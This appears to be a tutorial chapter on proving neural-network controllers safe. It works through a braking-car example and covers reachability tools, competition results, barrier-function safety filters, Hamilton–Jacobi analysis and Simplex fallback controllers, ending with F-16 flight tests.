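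### What boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models keep track of

A *box* stores only the range of each variable. Boxes take little computation, but they lose every relation between variables and grow when the plant's dynamics rotate the set of states. The smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45° has twice the square's area. If the set keeps rotating, this *wrapping error* builds up from step to step.

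A *zonotope* writes each variable as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example above, x = ε and u = −ε, so x + 0.1u is exactly 0.9ε. Stretching or rotating a zonotope only changes the multiples, so it causes no wrapping error. But zonotopes capture only linear relations. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) extends the idea to polynomial relations, which can include squares and products of the unknowns.

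A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For a car that starts at distance d with speed v and brakes at a constant rate a, the distance after t seconds is d − vt + at²/2, which is already a polynomial. The equations for a steering vehicle also involve sines and cosines. For angles up to 0.1 radians, a Taylor model can replace sin x with x and add an interval of ±0.00017. Because the polynomial is written in terms of the starting values, it preserves the link between a car's speed and its distance.

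Describing the reachable set in more detail takes more computation. Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER, which outputs the sets as boxes, with CORA, which uses zonotopes, on twelve problems in which time advances in fixed steps. CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight. For four of CLIPPER's ten, the specification was false and solving meant only computing the reachable sets. CORA was faster on three problems where a vehicle's changing heading rotates the set, but it failed on an aeroplane model with twelve state variables, which CLIPPER handled in 15 seconds.

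### What the tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH competition tests such tools on plants that move continuously. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools attempted twelve benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and receive the state directly instead of camera images. The table shows how many seconds the tools needed for some of the proofs. A dash means the report lists no result.

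| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67 | – | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | – | not proved |

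The cruise control problem is the most similar to the braking car example. A car travelling at about 30 m/s follows another that suddenly slows down. The following car must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it keeps this gap for five seconds.

The two navigation controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle. Engineers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made CORA's proof about 180 times faster.

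The quadrotor must climb to a set altitude within five seconds from a range of starting positions and speeds. CROWN-Reach proved that it does by splitting the starting set into 1,024 boxes, which took almost an hour. CORA proved it in 33 seconds without splitting the set. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but no tool has proved this for the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting states also leave little room for error. At the closest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s, so even a slight overestimate of the states the spacecraft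 can reach crosses the limit. JuliaReach did produce a proof when the range of starting speeds was halved.

A verdict can also depend on how the model represents the controller. In the single-pendulum problem, the angle must fall to 1 radian or less within half a second and stay between 0 and 1 for another half second. The controller computes a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this controller meets the requirement. immrax can only model a controller that adjusts its torque continuously, and in that model a simulation from one corner of the starting set misses the deadline. The pendulum also fails the requirement in the version Akinwande and colleagues tested, which replaces its smooth motion with straight-line steps. The verdicts differ because they concern different systems. Engineers can rely on a proof only if its model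 matches the timing of the real controller.

### Working backwards from a collision

Reachability analysis can also start from the unsafe set and work backward in time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that *may* reach a target from those that *must* reach it despite any disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A verifier can prove that a car avoids a collision by over-approximating the states that may lead to one and checking that no starting state is among them. Proving that a drone reaches its landing pad requires an under-approximation of the states that must lead there, because wrongly including even one state could invalidate the proof.

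Backward analysis is harder than forward analysis because a network computes a command from a state, and many different states can produce the same command. The FABRIC method therefore uses forward analysis for most of the time horizon and backward analysis for the rest, then checks that the two resulting sets of states do not overlap. In the experiments, at least three quarters of the steps were forward.

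Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found a way to apply backward analysis to the full collision-avoidance system. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can run the networks on each one.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every turn command instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near-collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 m) of each other horizontally at the same altitude, and divided all such situations into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept the states in which the system would have given the advice needed to reach that piece, and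 repeated the process from those states. If no earlier states remain, the piece is unreachable. If the states lead back to a point beyond the system's range of about 18.5 km, the aircraft can fly from there into a near-collision while following the rounded system's advice.

The search found such paths within a minute, and they also ended in near-collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one case a fast aircraft approached from behind while the protected aircraft was already moving out of its path. The system commanded a turn that brought the protected aircraft back into danger.

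The earlier Reluplex proofs remain valid, but they cover only single pieces of advice. A network can satisfy the property "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, advise a turn" and still choose a turn that leads to a collision half a minute later.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes and converge. Only seven ended in near-collisions, and the protected aircraft never flew faster than 105 m/s in those seven. Backward analysis found a near-collision in which it flew at 294 m/s.

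A proof that took about 32 minutes established safety for speeds of 305 to 366 m/s. It covers only the rounded system and checks for near-collisions only once per second. Engineers could make the proof apply to the aircraft's own software by building the rounding step into that software.

### Proofs without a time limit

Proving that cruise control is safe for five seconds does not rule out a crash in the sixth. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses induction to cover all future time. Suppose that from every state in some set, the system stays safe until the next command and is back in the set when that command arrives. The same argument then applies to every later command, so a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. The next section explains how engineers find these sets, which are called invariant sets.

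*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proofs of this kind. Its typical safety statement has the form

start → [(control; motion)\*] safe.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that the property holds after every possible run. For the car, the statement is that if it starts with enough room to stop, it will not have hit the lorry, however many decisions it has made. The program KeYmaera X checks the proofs. The logic handles differential equations well, but it is not designed for reasoning about the thousands of weights in a network.

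Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, divide the work between the logic and a neural network verifier. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that states which commands are safe in each state. The braking car, for example, may accelerate at rate a for the next 0.1 seconds if it could still stop afterwards by braking fully:

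d − 0.1v − 0.005a − (v + 0.1a)²/10 ≥ 0.

At a steady 20 m/s (a = 0), this requires 42 m, the same threshold as in the earlier property of the braking network. With full braking (a = −5), the left side reduces to the margin h. The car therefore has a permitted command whenever h is at least 0, and any permitted command keeps h at or above 0.

Once the logic has established that the envelope is safe, the verifier only has to prove that the network obeys it:

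if h ≥ 0, then the network's command satisfies the inequality above.

This property concerns only the network, but it guarantees that the whole loop stays safe for unlimited time. The ACAS Xu properties were chosen by hand and came with no such guarantee. Here, the proof about the plant determines what the verifier must check.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and this condition contains the square of the speed. The second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve between straight-line pieces and passes the resulting problems to an ordinary verifier. Mosaic then tests any counterexample against the exact formula, so the approximation does not produce false alarms.

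The analysis took 47 to 300 seconds for cruise-control networks. The researchers also examined eight networks from VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, they proved two networks safe and found dangerous advice in the other six. One network advised a climb and then reversed it to a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict".

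The largest network verified in the VerSAILLE paper had 270 ReLU units. VerSAILLE also needs a control envelope that someone has already proved safe, which exists for some well-studied problems such as car following and aircraft collision avoidance.

### Allowing for rounding and imprecise brakes

These proofs treat the network's output as an exact real number. When the car's margin h is exactly 0, the envelope allows only braking at exactly the maximum rate. If rounding changes the command from −5 to −4.99 m/s², the car leaves the set on which the proof depends. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) found this weakness in the earlier work's cruise-control envelope in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

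The problem can be described as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent adds errors up to a fixed limit. An envelope is *robust* if the first player can always keep the system safe. A simple example is a robot that can stop or drive towards a wall but cannot reverse. Stopping earlier does not make it safe, because small forward errors can add up until it hits the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can correct these errors, and the envelope becomes robust.

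For the braking car, engineers could plan every stop at 4 m/s² even though the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². Full braking could then fall short by up to 1 m/s² and still meet the plan. However, the planned stopping distance from 20 m/s would increase from 40 m to 50 m.

Teuber and colleagues revised the cruise-control envelope and proved it robust. They then verified a network with 256 ReLU units while allowing an error of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verification took about nine minutes, compared with two when assuming exact arithmetic. The tool Daisy then converted the network into code that uses 31- and 32-bit numbers and guaranteed that its rounding errors stay within that limit. The guarantee covers the controller's actual arithmetic for unlimited time, but it assumes that the car measures its distance and speed exactly.

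## Safe sets and barrier functions

A proof that covers unlimited time needs a set of states that the system never leaves. Engineers can use such a set to prove a finished controller safe, as in the previous section. They can also use it to correct a controller's commands during operation, even if that controller is unverified.

### Forward and control invariance

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, distinguish two properties. A set of states is *forward invariant* if the closed loop stays inside it forever after starting there. It is *control invariant* if some controller, working within the limits of the actuators, can make it forward invariant. Forward invariance depends on the controller in use, while control invariance depends only on the plant and its actuators.

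In the braking example, let u be the commanded acceleration in m/s², between −5 (full braking) and 3. The margin is still h = d − v²/10. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is control invariant, because full braking keeps h constant. But the set is not forward invariant under a controller that holds the car's speed constant, because that controller drives the car out of the set and into the lorry.

The set of all states without a collision (d ≥ 0) is not control invariant, because it includes states such as being 10 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, from which no command can prevent a collision. The set of states in which the car is parked is control invariant but useless for driving. Engineers therefore look for a control invariant set that is as large as possible.

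### The barrier condition

One way to stay inside the set is to ignore h until it reaches 0 and then brake fully. A *control barrier function* allows a smoother response by limiting how fast h can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α is positive and has units of per second. A large margin can shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of 0 cannot shrink at all. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state with h ≥ 0, at least one available command satisfies this condition.

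To see why the condition keeps h non-negative, multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt (h·e^(αt)) = (dh/dt + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The product h(t)·e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). With α = 1 per second, a margin that starts at 20 m is at least 7.4 m after one second and 2.7 m after two. This lower bound approaches 0 but stays positive, so the margin never becomes negative. The argument requires h(0) ≥ 0.

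For the car, the distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/5.

Full braking (u = −5) makes this 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. So h is a control barrier function. With α = 1, the condition becomes −v − vu/5 ≥ −h, and solving for u gives

u ≤ −5 + 5h/v.

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the lorry, h is 20 m and the condition permits no acceleration. At the same speed, it requires braking of 2.5 m/s² at 50 m and full braking at 40 m. If the driver keeps pressing the accelerator from 60 m, the braking builds to about 4.7 m/s² after four seconds, then eases off as the car slowly approaches the lorry without touching it. A designer who wants a gap can measure d to a point a few metres short of the lorry.

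The choice of α determines how early the car starts braking. For any α, the limit is u ≤ −5 + 5αh/v. With α = 0.5, a car at 20 m/s must stop accelerating at 80 m. With α = 10, it can hold its speed until 42 m, but then has to brake hard almost immediately.

### The safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between the controller and the actuators. It passes on the desired command u_des if that command satisfies the barrier condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes this as an optimization problem:

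minimize |u − u_des|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The braking car has only one command, so the filter outputs the smaller of u_des and −5 + 5h/v. Suppose a neural network controls the car, which is 50 m from the lorry at 20 m/s. If the network commands braking of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the network commands 4 m/s², the filter does not change it. The guarantee does not depend on how the network computes its command, so it holds even if the network is too large to verify.

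The filter also has a simple form when there are several commands, such as steering and braking. In many vehicle models, the rate of change of the state is f(x) + g(x)u, which is linear in the command u. The barrier condition is then linear in u as well:

a·u ≥ b, with a = ∇h·g and b = −αh − ∇h·f.

The vector a gives the effect of each command on h. The permitted commands lie on one side of a straight boundary, and the shortest way from a forbidden command to that boundary is perpendicular to it, along a. The nearest permitted command is therefore

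u = u_des + a(b − a·u_des)/|a|².

Van Wijk and colleagues explain that a formula of this kind is valid when the actuators have no limits. If the actuators have limits, the filter has to solve a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, at every decision.

### When no command is allowed

The filter only works if a permitted command exists, and a natural-looking choice of h can easily leave it without one. Suppose h is the distance d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, because the brakes affect the speed first and the distance only later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that a filter cannot enforce the condition in such a case, even with actuators that have no limits.

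*High-order* barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition twice. With α = 1, the first condition is −v ≥ −d, which means that ψ = d − v must not be negative. Applying the barrier condition to ψ gives −v − u ≥ −(d − v), or

u ≤ d − 2v.

This keeps a car with unlimited brakes safe. But at 40 m and 20 m/s, it still allows the car to hold its speed, even though a car that can brake at only 5 m/s² should already be braking fully. If this car follows the limit, the filter will require braking harder than 5 m/s² within half a second. By then no available command satisfies the condition, and the car can no longer stop in time.

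The set defined by ψ ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0 excludes every collision, but it is not control invariant for this car. Weather can also make a set lose control invariance. The margin h = d − v²/10 is a valid barrier function for brakes that deliver 5 m/s², but on a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², no command satisfies the barrier condition when h reaches 0.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance when the plant's equations are linear. The method identifies a region in which the filter always has a permitted command, and it also identifies conflicts that adjusting constants such as α cannot remove. For nonlinear systems, engineers can instead build the set around a trusted fallback controller, as the next section describes.

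### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi analysis* computes the largest control invariant set that avoids failure. It starts with a function ℓ(x) that is negative exactly in the failure states. For the car, ℓ can be the distance d. The *value* V(x) is the lowest ℓ reached from state x onwards when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. Failure is unavoidable if V is negative, so the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

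The best the car can do is brake fully, which stops it after v²/10 metres. Its value is therefore d − v²/10, which is exactly the margin h. Few systems have such a simple formula, so engineers usually compute V numerically. For a system that moves in discrete steps, *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u))}.

Here f(x, u) is the next state. The lowest future value of ℓ is the smaller of its present value and the lowest value it reaches after the best possible command.

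A computer can solve this equation on a grid of states. It first sets V equal to ℓ at every grid point, then repeatedly replaces V with the right-hand side. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the value for the car 10 m from the lorry at 20 m/s starts at 10 m. After five rounds, which cover half a second of full braking, it is 0.6 m. The sixth round lowers it to −1.1 m, which shows that a collision is unavoidable. After 40 rounds the value settles at −30 m, the margin calculated earlier.

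If the computation stops at a finite horizon, a positive value guarantees safety only up to that horizon. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the computed set approaches the largest safe set as the horizon grows, provided the failure states do not change over time.

The method's weakness is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, the two variables of the braking car need 10,000 grid points. Six variables need a trillion points, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per point, and each additional variable multiplies this by 100. The practical limit is roughly five or six state variables, according to the same work. Even small problems take seconds to minutes, so engineers generally run the analysis before the system enters service.

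The analysis can also allow for disturbances by treating the problem as a game. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from failure and an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within fixed limits. If the opponent can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², the value becomes d − v²/8, the margin for a car that brakes at 4 m/s².

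A filter that uses V alone can do nothing until V is almost 0 and then apply the strongest possible correction. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the Hamilton–Jacobi value with the barrier condition so that the correction can start earlier and increase gradually.

### Neural networks as certificates

To avoid the grid, researchers train a neural network to represent V or h. According to *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), they have tested neural barrier functions on systems with up to 16 state variables. But a trained network is only approximately right, and a small error near the edge of the set can let the system out. Engineers therefore treat the network as a candidate *certificate* that still needs a proof. A common procedure has four steps:

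1. Train the candidate on sampled states to satisfy the barrier condition.
2. Ask a verifier to prove, over the whole region of interest, that every state with a non-negative candidate value is free of failure and has an available command that satisfies the barrier condition.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and retrain.
4. Repeat until the verifier finds a proof.

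Suppose the network learns the function d − v²/12 for the braking car, which underestimates the braking distance. At 34 m and 20 m/s its value is 0.7 m, so the state counts as safe. Under full braking, the function falls at v/6, or 3.3 m/s, but the condition with α = 1 allows it to fall at no more than 0.7 m/s. The verifier reports the state as a counterexample, and retraining lowers the network's value there. If the network learns d − v²/8 instead, the proof succeeds, but the safe set is smaller than necessary.

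The second step is to check that a suitable command exists in every state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how to do this without searching over all commands. When dh/dt is linear in the command, the best command is always at a corner of the permitted set. This set has two corners for the braking car, full braking and full acceleration, and four for a car with separate limits on steering and braking. The verifier only has to check the best corner, using bound propagation and branch and bound.

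The value of dh/dt depends on how steeply the network's output changes with the state, so the verifier also needs bounds on the network's gradient. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to gradients. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any that give an inconclusive result. The paper compares it with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, on an ordinary desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Each row of the table is a different test problem, and a dash means there is no dReal result.

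| Units in each layer | Regions checked | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

The method proved all six certificates valid. Four of the networks have the same layer sizes, yet verification time ranged from under two seconds to 36 minutes, so the system being controlled can matter far more than network size. Most of the splitting was where the certificate or the barrier condition was close to 0, since even slightly loose bounds are inconclusive there.

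Training can also make certificates easier to verify. The α,β-CROWN tutorial describes *certified training*, which uses the verifier's own bounds in the training objective instead of relying only on counterexamples. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that verification was more than 11 times faster on their largest version of the drone problem, and the proof covered a region 164 times as large. Their certificates prove that the drone settles at its target, which requires a similar condition on how a function changes over time.

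*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) applies the train-and-verify loop to networks that approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value. The verifier proves a limit on how far the network deviates from the equation that defines V, and the method uses this limit to calculate which states are certainly safe. For example, if the learned value for the car were never more than 1 m too high, every state with a learned value of at least 1 m would be safe.

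### The cersyve benchmark

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces nine control tasks for testing such certificates. The VNN-COMP competition uses problems from this set under the name *cersyve*.

| State variables | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | Double integrator (an object pushed along a line), pendulum |
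| 3 | Unicycle avoiding an obstacle |
| 4 | Lane keeping, quadrotor in a vertical plane, pole balanced on a cart, point mass avoiding an obstacle |
| 5 | Robot dog avoiding an obstacle |
| 6 | Robot arm avoiding a wall |

Each problem combines the certificate, the controller and the plant's motion into a single network. The verifier must prove that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the safety constraint and leads to another accepted state. The input region is the whole state space, whereas robustness problems cover only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, but the networks are small. Ladner and colleagues list 12 problems with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the time limits average about a minute and a half per problem.

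Yang and colleagues produced verified certificates for all nine tasks, but plain retraining on counterexamples was not enough. Counterexamples become rare and hard to find as the number of state variables grows, and the verifier returns only one at a time. The researchers therefore added a stage that searches for many counterexamples at once, and called the verifier only when this search found almost none. Verification was also slow, taking more than two hours for one fairly small network with four state variables. They sped it up by training networks with fewer linear pieces, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to check.

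Retraining can also shrink the safe set until it is empty. A certificate that rejects every state satisfies both conditions but is useless. To counter this, the method searches for rejected states that satisfy the constraint and lead into the accepted set in one step, and trains the network to accept them. Yang and colleagues warn that training can still fail, for example because the set disappears or verification takes too long.

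### What the proofs assume

These methods prove statements about a mathematical model, and their models differ in ways that matter on the road.

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbances | Time between commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic barrier-function filter | Known equations, linear in the command | None | Zero: commands adjust continuously |
| Hamilton–Jacobi analysis | Known equations | None, or any within fixed limits | Zero, or one fixed step |
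| Vertovec and colleagues | Known equations, linear in the command | None | Zero |
| Yang and colleagues | Known equations for linear tasks, networks fitted to data for nonlinear ones | None | One fixed step |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted networks do not exactly match the original equations. Their proof for the pole on a cart therefore applies to the fitted model, and extending it to the real machine would require a separate bound on the fitting error. Proofs in fixed time steps also do not cover the moments between steps. All four methods assume that the controller knows the exact state. Later sections relax this assumption and the assumption of known dynamics.

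*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system stays inside a slightly larger set despite a disturbance. If the disturbance can lower dh/dt by up to w, the filter guarantees only dh/dt ≥ −αh − w. The same argument as before then applies to h + w/α, so h cannot fall below −w/α. With α = 1 per second and w = 0.5 m/s, the set grows by half a metre.

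This result requires the actuators to have strength in reserve, because the filter must push harder once h is negative. The braking car brakes fully when h is 0, so it has no reserve unless its designer plans for gentler stops, as in the previous section.

The time between commands limits the choice of α. Suppose α is 20 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a margin of 1 m. The condition lets the car hold its speed, which is safe if the filter can change the command an instant later. If the next decision comes after 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 m and its margin falls to −1 m. With α = 1 per second, the filter would require braking at 4.75 m/s² in the same state, and the margin would shrink by at most a tenth before the next decision. In general, when the filter holds the car's speed or slows it down, the margin shrinks by at most a fraction αΔ between decisions Δ seconds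 apart. With ten decisions a second, a car that never accelerates therefore stays in the safe set for any α up to 10 per second. If the car can also accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the margin can shrink by up to a further 2.4 cm between decisions, so the filter needs a small extra allowance.

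## Switching to a trusted fallback controller

A barrier-function filter needs a formula for a control invariant set, and for many nonlinear plants nobody has one. But engineers often have a simple manoeuvre they trust, such as full braking. They can let an unverified controller drive as long as that manoeuvre would still prevent an accident, and switch to the manoeuvre before it is too late.

### The Simplex architecture

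Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the physical system, while a simpler fallback controller always has a safe command ready. A decision module predicts which states the system could reach next and chooses which controller's command to send to the actuators.

The safety proof works by induction. Suppose the fallback could keep the car safe starting from its present state. The decision module passes on the network's command only if the fallback could still keep the car safe from every state the command might lead to by the next decision. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. In both cases, the fallback can still keep the car safe at the next decision, so the same argument applies there.

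As with a barrier-function filter, the guarantee holds for any unverified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the controller, but warns that they still need some confidence in the controller.

In the braking example, suppose the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the switch. At 20 m/s the car travels 4 m in that time and then needs 40 m to stop, so the latest switching distance is

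0.2 × 20 + 20²/10 = 44 m.

A module that decides ten times a second must switch slightly earlier, whenever the distance is below 46 m, because the car covers another 2 m before the next decision.

The guarantee rests on four conditions:

- **The state estimate is trustworthy.** If the lorry is 2 m closer than the module calculates, a switch at an estimated 44 m really happens at 42 m, and the car hits the lorry at 16 km/h.
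- **The prediction is sound.** The figure of 46 m assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the network can accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, the module must switch at about 50 m.
- **The fallback works from every state in which the module may switch.** On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the latest switching distance is 71 m instead of 44 m.
- **There is enough time to switch.** If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.2, a switch at 44 m leads to a collision at 28 km/h.

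The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If it returns control as soon as the car has room to spare, the network may drive straight back to the limit, making the car alternate between full braking and none. This wears out the brakes and alarms the passengers. A *latched* system avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as the car coming to a stop.

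### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

Proving in advance that the fallback always works can be the hardest part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that engineers can compute a fallback and a switching rule with standard methods if the plant's equations and limits are linear, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear plants. Their variant needs no such proof. At each step, it checks the fallback's current plan:

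1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller produces a plan that starts with this command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever, such as keeping the brakes on.
3. The decision module checks by simulation, or by reachability analysis if there are disturbances, that the plan keeps the system safe forever. If so, the plan replaces the one in memory. If not, the module keeps the old plan.
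4. The system carries out the first command of the plan in memory, and the module moves on to the next command.

Suppose the car is 43 m from the lorry at 20 m/s, and the brakes respond immediately. The network proposes holding the speed for 0.1 seconds, and the fallback adds full braking after that. This plan needs 2 + 40 = 42 m, so the module accepts it. At the next step the car is 41 m away and the network again proposes holding the speed. The new plan also needs 42 m, so the module rejects it and continues with the old one, braking fully and stopping the car 1 m short of the lorry.

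Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as the first plan in memory is safe and the module never accepts an unsafe one. Even a controller that crashes or enters an infinite loop cannot cause an accident, provided the module itself keeps running. If a check takes too long, the module abandons it and follows the plan in memory.

A module that rejects every new plan also satisfies this theorem, so a second theorem gives sufficient conditions for the unverified controller to stay in command throughout: it proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback controller can therefore cause needless stops, but not collisions.

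The researchers simulated fifteen F-16s, controlled by imperfect neural networks, crossing a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided when the networks were used alone, but with the run-time checks all fifteen stayed at least 1,500 feet (457 m) apart, in a pattern that resembled traffic on a roundabout.

### Backup sets and blending

A computer can simulate the system for only a limited time, but the fallback has to keep it safe forever. Engineers solve this with a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the fallback is known to keep the system safe. In the car example, this set can be all the states in which the car is parked short of the lorry. Any other state is safe if the fallback can bring the system from it into the backup set without violating a limit on the way.

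Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a single number. Let x(θ) be the predicted state after θ seconds under the fallback, and let T be the length of the prediction. The function h is non-negative when the system is within its limits, and h_b is non-negative inside the backup set. The safety value of the present state is

h_I = min{h_b(x(T)), lowest h(x(θ)) for θ from 0 to T}.

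If h_I is at least 0, the system stays within its limits for T seconds and ends in the backup set, where it is safe from then on.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the lorry and moving at 20 m/s. In a simulation of full braking, the car stops after four seconds, 10 m from the lorry. This is the smallest distance in the simulation, and it equals the margin d − v²/10, although the computer never used that formula. If the simulation lasted only three seconds, the car would still be moving at the end, and the module would wrongly treat the state as unsafe.

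Longer predictions allow more states to be accepted, but they are more sensitive to noise and model errors. With a larger backup set, shorter predictions are enough. The simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so a strict proof must allow for what happens between them.

Instead of switching abruptly, a controller can *blend* the two commands. Singletary and colleagues use

u = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_b, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I}),

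where u_des is the desired command, u_b is the fallback's command and β sets how early the fallback gains influence. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and only the fallback acts. They prove that this keeps the system inside the set.

In the car example, the safety value is the margin h, and β is 0.1 per metre. If the network commands a constant speed, the car brakes at 0.7 m/s² with a margin of 20 m, at 1.8 m/s² with 10 m and at 4.1 m/s² with 2 m. At 20 m/s with a margin of 20 m, the barrier-function filter with α = 1 would not brake. Blending does because λ depends only on the state, so even a safe command is partly replaced. But blending needs only one simulation per decision and no gradients, so it is practical for plants with many state variables.

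### The F-16 flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their method, Guardrails, on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight-control experiments. They ran fourteen scenarios over five flights in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. As far as they know, nobody had previously used barrier functions to control a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. AI can fly this aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break the limits.

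The predictions used a model with eight state variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor (the g-force on the pilot). The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction was shorter. The backup set consisted of the states in which the aircraft had completed the turn.

The researchers report that all fourteen scenarios succeeded. The table summarizes the six they describe in detail, with the two most complex in the last row. A *geofence* is a boundary that the aircraft must not cross.

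| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 feet (5,700 to 6,900 m) | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Altitude stayed within the limits, with mild oscillation near the floor |
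| Geofence | Flew straight at the boundary, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees, pulled up and crossed neither |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Repeatedly tried to break the limits, in one case during a ten-minute run | The aircraft crossed neither boundary, but the load factor slightly exceeded its limits |

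Although the tests were successful in practice, the load factor exceeded its limits because Guardrails restricted only the command. The model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag, but the real response is more complicated and can overshoot. The researchers suggest leaving a margin below the limit or using a more detailed model.

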